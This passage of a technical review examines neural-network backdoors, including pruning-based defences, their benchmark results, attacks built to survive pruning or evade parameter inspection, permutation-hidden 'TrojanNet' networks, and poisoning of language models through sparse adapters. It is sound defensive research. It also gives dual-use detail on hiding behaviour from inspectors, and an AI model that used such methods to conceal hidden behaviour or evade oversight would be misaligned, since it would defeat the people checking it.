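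Mask entries can be anything between 0 and 1 during the search, because a mask of only zeros and ones is hard to optimise. Each of the 2,000 iterations makes the changes more harmful, then adjusts the mask to counter them. At the end, the method removes every neuron whose mask entry is below 0.2. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so a small set of clean images is enough to fit the mask.

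With 500 clean images, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 3.98% for the sixth, a clean-label attack. Clean accuracy fell by 1.47 percentage points on average. It fell most for the BadNets attack, from 93.73% to 90.20%. Fine-Pruning with the same 500 images left an ASR of 65.39% for Blend, an attack that mixes a pattern into the whole image, compared with 0.46% for ANP.

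These results are better evidence of where a backdoor is located than those of Fine-Pruning. ANP removes only about 5% of the neurons in ResNet-18 and leaves all other weights at their original values, so retraining cannot have weakened the backdoor. At least some of the removed neurons were necessary for it. Removing them lowered test accuracy by only 1.47 points, or about 150 of 10,000 images, so by this measure they are separate from the clean task. But test accuracy is a coarse measure, and removing neurons that matter only for rare kinds of image might not visibly change it.

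A neuron can also be necessary for the backdoor without being the one that detects the trigger. If the signal from the trigger passes through several layers, cutting it in any of them disables the backdoor. In a small digit classifier, Wu and Wang found that the same backdoor was easier to separate from the clean task in one layer than in another. Removing two neurons from the second layer left an ASR of 0.43% and a clean accuracy of 99.04%. Removing 150 neurons from the fully connected layer left an ASR of 4.42% and lowered clean accuracy to 92.48%.

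Removing an equal number of random neurons would show how much the choice of neurons matters. Wu and Wang's experiments with different settings partly substitute for this test, and they show that the number of neurons removed does not alone explain the drop in attack success rate (ASR). Against the Blend attack, the standard search removed 233 neurons and left an ASR of 0.46%. A version that took ten steps instead of one to find the worst changes removed 296 neurons but left an ASR of 31.34%.

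In another experiment, they dropped the worst-case term and fitted the mask only to clean accuracy. No mask entry came close to zero, but removing the neurons with the smallest entries, just over 5% of the total, still gave a low ASR. Clean accuracy began to fall considerably at about the same point. The backdoor neurons seem to be among those the clean task needs least, but clean accuracy alone does not clearly separate them from neurons the task does need.

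When Wu and Wang stopped the search after only 20 iterations, the ASR fell as they removed more neurons, then rose again once they had removed more than 10%. They attribute this to the search not having fully separated the backdoor neurons from the rest. The damaged network may also have started assigning ordinary images to the target class, as a Trojan ticket might. Measuring how often it assigns untriggered images to that class would distinguish the two explanations.

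### Unlearning the clean task

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) describes a method that exposes the backdoor by first training the network to misclassify clean images, stopping when accuracy is close to random guessing. This training uses no triggered images, so the backdoor should largely survive. The network then tends to output the target class for every clean image.

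In the second stage, the method keeps the damaged weights fixed and learns a mask over the filters that reduces the error on the same clean images. With $\theta$ for the original weights, the two stages are

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}(\theta), \qquad m = \arg\min_{m \in [0,1]^n}\, \mathcal{L}(m \odot \hat\theta),$$

where the maximisation starts from the original weights and ends early. A network that gives nearly every image the target label improves when the mask turns down the filters that favour this label. The method takes low mask entries as a sign of the backdoor and removes the corresponding filters from the original, undamaged network.

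The first stage is also relevant to Trojan tickets because it indicates that a backdoored network can default to predicting the target class when it loses its ability to classify clean inputs. But unlearning damages a network differently from magnitude pruning, so winning tickets may not behave this way.

The method works only if the damaged network favours the target class. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, object that the published evidence for this lacks a diverse range of settings. In their tests, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning preserved clean accuracy well but left a high median attack success rate.

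### A mask and its inverse

The same research group later proposed its own method in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, which learns a mask that should remove the backdoor together with an inverse that should keep it. Each channel has two adjustable numbers between 0 and 1. The number $a$ determines which of the two masks keeps the channel, and $s$ determines whether either mask may remove it at all. The mask $m$ and its inverse $\bar m$ are

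$$m = \sigma\big(\kappa(a - \tfrac12)\big) + s\,\sigma\big(\kappa(\tfrac12 - a)\big), \qquad \bar m = \sigma\big(\kappa(\tfrac12 - a)\big) + s\,\sigma\big(\kappa(a - \tfrac12)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\kappa = 20$. For example, if $a = 0.9$ and $s = 0$, then $m$ is almost 1 and $\bar m$ almost 0, so the mask keeps the channel and the inverse removes it. If $s = 1$, both are exactly 1 whatever the value of $a$, and the channel belongs to both subnetworks.

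The method needs these shared channels. Without them, the mask and its inverse would have to split every layer so that each still left a connected network. In the experiments, between 0.16% and 13.03% of the channels could be removed, depending on the network and the data, so the two subnetworks shared at least 86%. The method searches for a small set of channels that determines whether the network shows clean or backdoor behaviour, rather than for two parallel networks like those in Gu and colleagues' original drawing.

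The method compares two networks' outputs using the class probabilities $p$ and $q$ they assign to an image. The sum $\langle p, q\rangle = \sum_c p_c q_c$ is the probability that a class drawn from $p$ matches one drawn independently from $q$. The agreement loss $A(p,q) = -\log\langle p,q\rangle$ is small when the outputs match, and the disagreement loss $D(p,q) = -\log(1 - \langle p,q\rangle)$ is small when they differ.

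The method starts with clean images only. It adjusts the masks until the masked network $f_m$ agrees with the original network $f$, and the inversely masked network $f_{\bar m}$ disagrees with it. The inverse now removes channels that are important to the clean task. The inner problem then looks for a change $r$ to each clean image $x$ that could stand in for the unknown trigger:

$$\min_{r}\; D\big(f(x+r),\, f(x)\big) + A\big(f(x+r),\, f_{\bar m}(x+r)\big).$$

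The first term rewards a change that alters the original network's prediction, and the second rewards one that produces the same prediction in the inversely masked network. Since that network lacks channels important to the clean task, the change has to work through the remaining channels, which should include those that implement the backdoor.

The outer problem adjusts the masks in response. With $\hat x = x + r$, it minimises

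$$\begin{aligned} &A\big(f_m(x), f(x)\big) + A\big(f_m(\hat x), f(x)\big) + D\big(f_{\bar m}(\hat x), f(x)\big) \\ &\quad + A\big(f(\hat x), f_{\bar m}(\hat x)\big) + D\big(f_{\bar m}(x), f(x)\big) + \lambda\,\bar s, \end{aligned}$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of all the values of $s$. The first two terms push the masked network to treat both the clean and the altered image as the original network treated the clean one. The next two preserve the effect of the alteration on the inversely masked network, and the fifth makes that network fail on clean images. The method solves the inner problem again after each adjustment of the masks. (The paper presents the last term as protection against excessive pruning. By the formulas for the masks, however, a smaller $s$ makes more channels removable.)

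The inverse subnetwork has low clean accuracy because the fifth term forces it to, so this is not a finding about the network. The published results also do not show whether the inverse subnetwork is sufficient for the backdoor, because they are for the masked network, which should no longer contain the backdoor.

Some evidence suggests that the search finds the actual backdoor. In most experiments, the share of altered images classified as the target class was higher than chance, even though the method is not given the target class. The higher this share, the lower the attack success rate after pruning.

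The initial phase with clean images matters for some attacks. In a test on German traffic signs, skipping it raised the remaining ASR from 1.1% to 56.1% for the input-aware attack, which gives each image its own trigger. For BadNets, the ASR was below 1% either way. Increasing $\lambda$ from 10 to 15 also raised the input-aware attack's ASR, from 1.1% to 52.1%. A defender who cannot measure the ASR would not notice that the setting was wrong.

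### Comparisons across attacks and amounts of data

Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 defences, about half of which use pruning, against eight attacks. The tests covered four network designs, three datasets and three poisoning ratios, for a total of 122,236 experiments. Fine-Pruning was the oldest of the pruning methods, but none of the later ones improved on its median performance. Four of them, including ANP, performed about as well.

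This result is much less favourable to ANP than Wu and Wang's own comparison, which mainly used one network design and one dataset. Fine-Pruning's good results cannot be credited to pruning alone, because the method also fine-tunes the network on clean images. Even so, the ASR remained high in a long tail of cases.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* uses the same 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning ratio. The table gives medians for different amounts of clean data. The loss of clean accuracy is relative to the accuracy before treatment, so a 10% loss turns 90% accuracy into 81%. The defences FT-SAM and SAU fine-tune the whole network without pruning it.

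| Method | ASR, 2 images per class | ASR, 10 per class | ASR, 100 per class | Accuracy loss, 2 per class | Accuracy loss, 10 per class | Accuracy loss, 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 29.5% | 6.0% | 12.4% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 51.4% | 25.2% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 71.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Invertible masks | 5.6% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 17.3% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
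| FT-SAM | 4.6% | 4.8% | 3.3% | 19.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| SAU | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 23.5% | 11.6% | 4.5% |

Invertible masks have by far the lowest ASR of the pruning methods when clean data are scarce, but they also lose the most clean accuracy. With two images per class, the median loss would reduce an accuracy of 93% to about 77%, although the paper calls the increase in loss marginal. No pruning method in the comparison, including three that the table leaves out, combines a median ASR below 5% with a median accuracy loss below 5%. Backdoor and clean behaviour can therefore be separated almost completely in some networks, as in Wu and Wang's results, but these methods do not typically achieve this, and better masks may exist that none of them finds.

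Robust accuracy recovered less than one would expect from the ASR figures. With 100 clean images per class, median robust accuracy was 21.2% below the original clean accuracy after pruning with invertible masks and 56.9% below it after ANP, although ANP's median ASR was only 16.7%. Some triggers alter the whole image, which may make it harder for any network to recognise. Testing a network without a backdoor on the same triggered images would show how much of the shortfall comes from this.

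The results depend strongly on the attack. Blended (also called Blend) and SSBA, which adds a barely visible pattern specific to each image, were the hardest to remove for most of the methods that Dunnett and colleagues examined closely. Even the simple BadNets patch, the oldest of the attacks, gave very variable results. The network design also mattered. ANP left a noticeably higher median ASR in MobileNet, a small network for devices with little computing power, than in the other designs. The poisoning ratio made less difference.

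Pruning was generally less sensitive than fine-tuning to a shortage of clean data, although ANP's ASR rose considerably. Most methods also have settings that the defender must choose without being able to measure the ASR. The defender can use clean images to tell whether a method has removed too much, but not whether it has removed too little.

Invertible masks also fail in some cases that the medians don't show. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, they left an ASR of 90.1% for BadNets with ten clean images per class, and 63.0% with a hundred. The paper describes the method as scaling effectively to larger images, which fits its results for two other attacks but not for BadNets. In a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small pieces, the method removed BadNets almost completely but left ASRs of 67% to 73% for the input-aware attack.

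In another test, an attacker could query the pruned network without limit and adjust each triggered image until it reached the target class again. On traffic signs, this restored the ASR to between 19% and 98% in ten combinations of attack and network. Part of the backdoor may have survived the pruning, but showing this would require running the same test on a network without a backdoor, because an attacker can often find small changes that push images into a chosen class there too.

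Dunnett and colleagues also question whether filters divide naturally into clean ones and backdoor ones. They cite earlier measurements of the average change in each filter's output when the trigger is added to an image. Most filters' outputs changed at least somewhat, and the filters did not form two distinct clusters. Dunnett and colleagues take this as a sign that pruning may not be the best approach. However, a filter that responds to coloured edges will respond to a coloured patch in any network, whether or not a backdoor uses its output. The measurements are therefore evidence against dividing filters by activity, but they do not show how many filters the backdoor needs.

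### Attacks that pruning does not remove

The methods above assume that a backdoor depends on neurons that stand out in some way. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tests this assumption on 12 common attacks and 17 defences. The attacks hide the trigger in the image or make triggered images look ordinary in the network's internal representation, but they still produce prominent backdoor neurons, and defences that examine the network's parameters can mitigate them. The paper also introduces Grond, an attack that limits how much the backdoor changes the parameters, making the backdoor less conspicuous to such defences. The neurons that pruning removes may therefore be a by-product of common attacks rather than something every backdoor needs.

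The pruning-aware attack by Liu and colleagues, which makes clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons, is direct evidence for this possibility. In the face recognition network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both kinds of input. In that layer, only about 3% of neurons were active in the traffic sign network and 15% in the speech network. Clean accuracy before pruning was about the same as with the ordinary attack, except in the traffic sign network, where it was 82.0% instead of 84.9%.

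Pruning by activity failed against all three networks. For faces, clean accuracy was below 23% by the time the ASR fell. For speech, reducing the ASR to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% under the ordinary attack. For traffic signs, the ASR stayed high even as clean accuracy declined. Liu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor can work without neurons of its own, either through how strongly a neuron responds or by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate.

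Although the clean and backdoor behaviours activate the same neurons, a mask over individual weights might still separate them. Fine-tuning on clean data should also work better here than against the ordinary attack, because clean inputs activate the neurons that the backdoor uses. It did for traffic signs, where fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 41.9%, compared with 92.1% for the ordinary attack. For speech it worked less well, leaving an ASR of 52% compared with 43.5%.

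Pruning the speech network before fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to 0%. Liu and colleagues say this pruning removes only dormant decoy neurons that play no part in the backdoor, but that does not explain why it made such a difference. Either the supposed decoys affected how the network responded to fine-tuning, or the pruning also removed neurons that the backdoor used.

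## Whether sparse networks inherit backdoors from poisoned data

The defences above prune a network after training. A network can also be sparse during training, for example when a user retrains a winning ticket or when a device has too little memory for all the weights. If such networks learned backdoors less readily than dense ones, sparse training would itself be a defence.

A sparse network can acquire a backdoor from its training data or from starting weights that already contain one. Its mask may also contribute, if pruning on poisoned data preferentially keeps connections that respond to the trigger. Chen and colleagues found that their tickets keep the backdoor up to about 90% sparsity, but the mask, the weights from epoch 3 and the retraining all depend on poisoned data, so this result does not separate the three sources.

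### Telling the data, the mask and the weights apart

To separate these influences, one could train two networks from the same random initial weights, one on clean data and one on poisoned data, and prune both. One could then apply either mask to early weights from either run and retrain the result on clean or poisoned data. The table lists the eight combinations and whether anyone appears to have measured the attack success rate (ASR) for each. "Clean" includes random masks and random starting weights, since neither depends on the trigger.

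| Mask | Starting weights | Retraining data | ASR measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Poisoned | Poisoned | Yes |
| Poisoned | Clean | Poisoned | Yes, at extreme sparsity |
| Clean | Poisoned | Poisoned | No |
| Clean | Clean | Poisoned | Yes, with random masks |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | Clean | Only with masks meant to remove the backdoor |
| Poisoned | Clean | Clean | No |
| Clean | Poisoned | Clean | No |
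| Clean | Clean | Clean | Yes |

Chen and colleagues tested poisoned masks with poisoned retraining. Their success with SNIP, which normally starts from random weights, suggests that poisoned starting weights are not essential. Fine-Pruning combines a mask from a poisoned network with clean retraining, but that mask is designed to disable the backdoor, so it provides little evidence about ordinary tickets.

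Retraining a poisoned mask with clean weights on clean data would isolate the mask's effect. The ASR would probably be low, because nothing in clean data links the trigger to the target class. A more sensitive test would compare how many poisoned images a subnetwork needs to learn the backdoor with a mask from a poisoned run and with a mask from a clean run. The number of poisoned images is a better measure than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that attack success in language models depends mainly on how many poisoned examples they are trained on. In its fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the amount of clean data had very little effect on the ASR.

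Weights alone can carry a backdoor into a network that has never trained on the trigger. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, trained a five-layer image classifier on clean data, trained a copy of it further on poisoned data, and exchanged layers between the two. The clean network acquired the backdoor when it received a single fully connected layer from the poisoned copy, but not when it received all the other layers. The copy started out as the clean network, so the layers left in place were probably still similar in both, and the exchange might fail between networks trained separately. The researchers also did no retraining after the exchange, so the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive further training on clean data.

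### Tickets from poisoned clients

In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train copies of a network on their own data. A server averages the results into a global network without seeing the data, so a malicious client can poison its data unnoticed. LotteryFL reduces the load on small devices by having each client find its own ticket. In every round, a client prunes its network, applies the mask to the current global weights, trains the remaining weights and sends them back.

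Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied whether lottery tickets are vulnerable to backdoors. Most of their experiments use one network at a time rather than a group of clients. They poisoned 5% of the training data with a white or randomly patterned 4-by-4-pixel square. They used Early-Bird tickets, which need only brief training before pruning, and removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the channels.

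They then retrained each ticket from the poisoned run twice, once on clean data to measure clean accuracy and once on poisoned data to measure the ASR. The table gives the results for the white square with 70% of the channels removed.

| Network and data | Clean accuracy, ticket from clean run | Clean accuracy, ticket from poisoned run | ASR, dense network | ASR, ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.60% | 92.34% | 95.59% | 96.69% |
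| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 69.91% | 63.00% | 87.50% | 90.59% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.05% | 90.06% | 97.28% | 97.22% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 70.04% | 65.04% | 89.03% | 89.67% |

The tickets learned the backdoor as well as the dense networks did. With the random pattern, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 99% throughout. But a ticket's clean accuracy and ASR come from separate retraining runs, so they do not describe a single network that does both tasks. Yin and colleagues also did not report the ASR after retraining on trigger-free data, which would have shown whether a ticket keeps the backdoor.

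Yin and colleagues conclude that LotteryFL is as vulnerable as ordinary federated learning, based on their finding that pruned and dense networks are about equally vulnerable when trained individually. They don't compare the two federated methods or report an ASR for a global network assembled from several clients.

They also call the loss of clean accuracy insignificant, which fits CIFAR-10 better than CIFAR-100, where it reaches almost seven points. The mask may cause part of this loss. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, the gap between the clean and poisoned runs is 2.1 points without pruning and 6.9 points with 70% of the channels removed. The gap without pruning cannot come from a mask, which suggests that poisoned weights carried over into retraining, or that the dense network was never retrained on clean data.

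Poisoning changed which channels survived. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the masks from the clean and poisoned runs had a similarity of 67.4% at the lowest pruning rate and 58.3% at the highest. Yin and colleagues compare this with 100% for two clean runs, but those runs used identical data and random seeds, so they could not differ. A better baseline is the agreement expected by chance. If similarity means the share of channels that both masks treat alike, two random masks that each remove a share $p$ of the channels agree on average on

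$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

of them, which is 58% for $p = 0.7$. The two ResNet-18 masks therefore had hardly more in common than random ones, yet the ticket from the poisoned run still reached 90% clean accuracy. At this level of pruning, many different sets of channels seem to work. The agreement was better for VGG-16, at 77.4%, and in both networks it was greatest for the channels that a clean network keeps longest under pruning.

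In the proposed defence, the server compares the clients' masks, flags unusual ones and fine-tunes the corresponding tickets on its own clean data before averaging. In a test, Yin and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 equally among ten clients and poisoned three of them. The poisoned tickets were visibly less similar to the clean ones than the clean ones were to each other. Comparing clean clients with each other is a better control than comparing two identical runs, because the clean clients had different images. But the test covers only one arrangement of clients, and Yin and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor the ASR after the defence. Clients with different kinds of images would probably have dissimilar masks even without an attack.

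### Confining each client to part of the network

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Lockdown*, also compare masks, but they remove individual weights instead of flagging whole clients. They first tried to prune a finished federated network by removing channels whose output can change unusually strongly with their input. This method worked on a network trained in one place, but in the federated network, reducing the ASR to about 30% also lowered clean accuracy by about 35 points, because the channels were much more alike in sensitivity and size. They call this the poison-coupling effect. The evidence for it comes from one network of each kind, and it means that the backdoor channels are hard to recognise, but the clean task does not necessarily use them.

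Lockdown therefore keeps the clients apart during training:

1. The server chooses a random mask that keeps 25% of the weights and gives it to all clients.
2. Each client trains only the weights in its mask, drops the smallest ones, and sends its weights and new mask to the server.
3. The server averages the changes. In the next round, each client adds as many weights as it dropped, choosing those with the largest gradients, which are the ones that most strongly affect the error on its own data.
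4. After 200 rounds, the server sets weight $j$ to zero unless $\sum_i m_{ij} \ge \theta$, where $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the mask of client $i$ includes the weight. With 40 clients, $\theta$ is 20.

Weights that serve only the backdoor should have small gradients on clean data. Clean clients would then leave them out of their masks, and the final step would remove them.

In the main test, four of the 40 clients were malicious and poisoned half of their images, which is about 5% of all the data if every client has the same amount. The network was a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues tested both ordinary attackers and attackers who knew about the defence. The table gives results for clients with the same mix of classes ("even") and with different mixes ("uneven").

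| Training and attack | Clean accuracy, even | ASR, even | Clean accuracy, uneven | ASR, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | 91.0% | 66.1% | 88.8% | 86.4% |
| Lockdown | 90.1% | 7.1% | 86.1% | 3.4% |
| Lockdown, attackers keep the initial mask | 89.9% | 63.5% | 86.8% | 86.3% |
| The same, with faster changes to the masks | 88.5% | 3.5% | 85.7% | 4.6% |
| Lockdown, attackers know the final mask | 89.3% | 44.7% | 86.8% | 86.3% |

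Against ordinary attackers, Lockdown nearly eliminates the backdoor but lowers clean accuracy by one to three points. Robust accuracy rises from 32.9% to 83.7% with evenly distributed data, so the network usually classifies stamped images correctly. The defence is less effective against attackers who poison only 5% of their images, lowering the ASR from 17.3% to 7.6% with uneven data. Huang and colleagues suggest that lightly poisoned clients have masks closer to those of clean clients.

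Attackers who keep the initial mask provide the clearest evidence that sparse networks can learn backdoors from poisoned data. They train only a random quarter of the weights, chosen without reference to the trigger, yet reach almost the same attack success rate (ASR) as in ordinary federated learning. When no client changes its mask, the ASR is 49.4% with even data and 85.3% with uneven data. Without attackers, the ASR under Lockdown is below 2%. Poisoned data are therefore enough to plant a backdoor at 75% sparsity, without help from the mask or the starting weights.

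The defence therefore depends on attackers and clean clients choosing different weights, not on sparsity alone. These differences are small. At the default setting, a client at first replaces 0.01% of each layer's weights per round, and this rate gradually falls to zero, so the client replaces at most about 1% during training. If the defence disables the backdoor by removing the few weights that attackers add, then the backdoor needs those weights and the clean task largely does not. In one network, Huang and colleagues found that the filter contributing most to the target class was missing from a clean client's mask.

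But the final step also removes the weights that no client trained, which still have their random starting values. Removing them may cause part of the drop in ASR. As a control, one could remove the untrained weights and an equal number of randomly chosen trained ones.

Changing the masks faster stops attackers who keep the initial mask, but Huang and colleagues found no remedy against those who know the final mask. They consider this second attack unlikely because it requires information from the server or from other clients. With uneven data, the published results for the two attacks are identical in every number, so one set may be a copying error. Lockdown does not meet the stricter standard set by *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), that a defence should withstand attackers with full information because it would then withstand weaker ones too. The paper's full-information attacks broke existing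 federated defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and in some cases with one.

### Other kinds of sparse training

Lockdown's clients use a form of dynamic sparse training, in which a network stays sparse but its mask changes as it learns. Nobody appears to have tested how readily a single network trained this way learns a backdoor. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) reports that such networks can be more robust to corrupted images than dense ones, particularly at sparsities of 10% to 50%. This does not suggest that they would resist backdoors, because using the trigger helps a network fit poisoned training data, whereas corruption is something it has to ignore.

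The main evidence on pruning before training is the SNIP result. A fixed mask can also hold a backdoor that the dense network does not show. *Silent Until Sparse* (2025) describes an attack in which the backdoor activates only after the user prunes the network.

Language models are often fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights $W$ unchanged and adds a product of two much smaller trained matrices, $BA$. *SCOUT* (2025) reports a higher ASR with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, than with LoRA. But full fine-tuning also raised clean accuracy by an average of 6.3 points, so LoRA may have learned both tasks less well. LoRA also limits the rank of the change to the weights but doesn't make that change sparse.

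Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, add sparsity to LoRA. For an input $x$, their adapter adds

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\, B\, \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)\big)$$

to the layer's output, where $r$ is the number of rows in $A$, $\alpha$ is a scaling constant, and TopK sets all but the $k$ largest entries to zero. In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, at most 8 of 64 entries are active for each token, or piece of text. Training can still change all the weights in the adapter, so this is sparsity of activity rather than a mask over weights.

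Forty-five models with sparse adapters and 30 with ordinary ones were trained on 10,000 instructions, plus 500 poisoned copies that pair a trigger tag with a fixed hateful reply. All 75 models gave this reply to at least 94% of prompts with the trigger tag and to at most 0.5% of prompts with a harmless tag, so the reply depended on which tag was present.

Sparsity did not prevent the backdoor, but it affected how widely the backdoor spread across each adapter's entries. Masiak and colleagues searched each adapter for a set of entries that produces the backdoor on its own and whose removal eliminates it. When they adapted nine layers of Gemma-2-2B, the median set contained 7.4% of the entries in the sparse adapters and 69.4% in the ordinary ones.

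## Hiding or placing a backdoor in chosen weights

The results for sparse adapters suggest that the training method affects how widely a backdoor spreads. Attackers and defenders have also deliberately chosen which weights in a network hold a hidden behaviour, from about a hundred weights to all of them.

### One set of weights with two functions

Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, trained a single network to do a public task with its weights in the stored order and a secret task with the same weights reordered. They call the hidden network a TrojanNet. In their scenario, a spy publishes a harmless-looking image classifier, and an accomplice who knows a secret key extracts a stolen model from it. The key determines a random-looking permutation of the weights within each layer.

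Suppose the key puts the four weights from the earlier mask example, 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2, in the order 3, 1, 4, 2. The weights are then 0.3, 0.8, −1.2 and −0.05. For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), a neuron with the stored weights computes 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. After the permutation, it computes 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9. With ReLU, the permutation therefore changes the neuron from active to dormant.

Let $h$ be the network in its stored order and $h_\pi$ the network after the permutation $\pi$. Training minimises the sum of the average penalties on $B$ public examples and $B'$ secret ones:

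$$L(w) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ell_{\text{public}}\big(h(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \frac{1}{B'}\sum_{i=1}^{B'} \ell_{\text{secret}}\big(h_\pi(\tilde{x}_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big).$$

Both terms depend on the same list of weights $w$. In the example, the weight 0.3 is third in the public network and first in the secret one. Its gradient is the sum of the public task's gradient for the third position and the secret task's gradient for the first.

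Guo and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 with four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographed house numbers and German traffic signs. The table gives the test accuracy for each task, with the correct key used for secret tasks.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 94.45% | 75.14% | 97.94% | 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in one network | 94.33% | 75.15% | – | – |
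| CIFAR-10 and traffic signs in one network | 94.00% | – | – | 97.41% |
| All four in one network | 93.83% | 74.89% | 97.73% | 97.52% |
| Separate networks, group normalisation | 93.35% | 68.22% | 97.87% | 97.83% |
| All four in one network, group normalisation | 90.04% | 65.81% | 96.75% | 97.11% |

Adding a second task barely lowers accuracy, and even four tasks lower it only slightly. The first four rows use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel with a few stored numbers. Guo and colleagues stored a separate set of these numbers for each key, and an inspector who found the extra sets would suspect a hidden task. Group normalisation doesn't need the extra sets because it calculates the scale from each image. With it, four tasks lower accuracy more noticeably, by about three points on CIFAR-10.

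Apart from the normalisation, both functions use every weight, so hiding a second function does not require unused parameters. Setting a weight to zero removes it from both networks, although pruning might damage one task more than the other.

Hiding networks in shared weights requires capacity. Guo and colleagues attribute their results to the network having more capacity than one task needs, and two further experiments support this. When ten keys shared one ResNet-50, the average accuracy of the ten networks fell by 1.5% on CIFAR-10 and 2.9% on CIFAR-100, and it fell further in the smaller ResNet-18. The networks also performed about as well as networks compressed to use a tenth as many distinct weight values. A network can therefore have spare capacity even when all its weights are in use.

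Unlike a backdoor, which is activated by a trigger in the input, a TrojanNet performs its secret task only after someone rearranges its weights. It shows what a set of weights can hold, but not what training on poisoned data would put there.

### How hard the hidden network is to detect

An inspector who suspects a particular secret task could collect labelled examples of it and look for a permutation that makes the network good at it. Guo and colleagues ask whether, for a given network, set of examples and threshold, any permutation brings the average error below the threshold. They prove that this yes-or-no problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

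The proofs use linear models with a single list of weights. In one proof, the weights are the numbers from 1 to $n$, and each example tests whether the weight in one position is larger than the weight in another. Finding a good permutation then amounts to solving an ordering problem known to be NP-complete.

The theorem supports a narrower claim than Guo and colleagues' conclusion that detection is computationally infeasible. It concerns the hardest cases, and a trained ResNet-50 may not be one. It also covers all permutations, whereas the scheme uses only those that a key can generate. An inspector who knows the scheme could try likely keys, which might work if the key is a memorable password. The theorem also does not rule out other kinds of evidence, such as the extra normalisation numbers.

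Even a fast solution to the problem would not show that someone had hidden a network, because the weights of a network with nothing hidden in it can also be rearranged to perform another task. Guo and colleagues took networks trained only on a public task and rearranged their weights to match, as closely as possible, those of a network trained on another task. A rearranged CIFAR-100 network classified 90.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.35% for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Across the six pairs of tasks they report, accuracy ranged from 89.5% to 95.4%.

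These networks had no secret task hidden in their weights, because the information about the second task came from the permutation. One convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 36,864 weights, and specifying one of their possible orders takes about 506,000 bits, or nearly 14 bits per weight. A key has at most a few hundred bits and is fixed before training, so a TrojanNet must hold the secret task in its weights. The same distinction applies to pruning, because a mask chosen after training can also supply information that the weights lack, as masks over random weights show.

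### A detector in a few channels

A backdoor can also occupy its own small part of the network. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained a very narrow network, usually one channel wide, to respond only to the trigger. They then substituted it for one channel in each layer of a trained classifier. The narrow network exchanges no signals with the neighbouring channels, and its output affects only the score of the target class. This resembles the two parallel networks that Gu and colleagues drew, except that the narrow network sits inside the existing one.

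The attacker needs to know the network's design but not its weights, and can reuse the detector in any network of that design. Each row of the table gives the median results for ten replacements. For CIFAR-10, the replacements were in ten separately trained networks. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they were at ten random positions in one network.

| Network and data | ASR | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
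|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 0.24 |
| Wide-ResNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 99.66% | 0.64 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 99.74% | 3.45 |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 99.65% | 9.37 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 99.92% | 1.28 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 100.00% | 5.68 |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 99.91% | 13.56 |

Qi and colleagues say the detector makes up less than 0.05% of VGG-16. A path one channel wide through that network's 13 convolutional layers has only 135 weights, with 27 in the first layer, which takes in three colours, and nine in each of the other twelve. To isolate the path, the attack must also set about 71,000 other weights to zero in the standard design, or 0.5% of the convolutional weights.

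Some networks did much worse than the median. Clean accuracy fell below 70% in three of the ten ResNet-110 networks, and in one of them it fell from 93.33% to 27.88%. Qi and colleagues give two possible causes of such losses. The network may lose an important channel, or the detector may respond to ordinary images. They used one detector for each architecture, and it receives no signals from the rest of the network, so its output for a given image should be the same in all ten. The large differences between the networks therefore probably come from the lost channels. A detector can be separate from the clean task after the replacement even if the channels it replaced were important to that task before.

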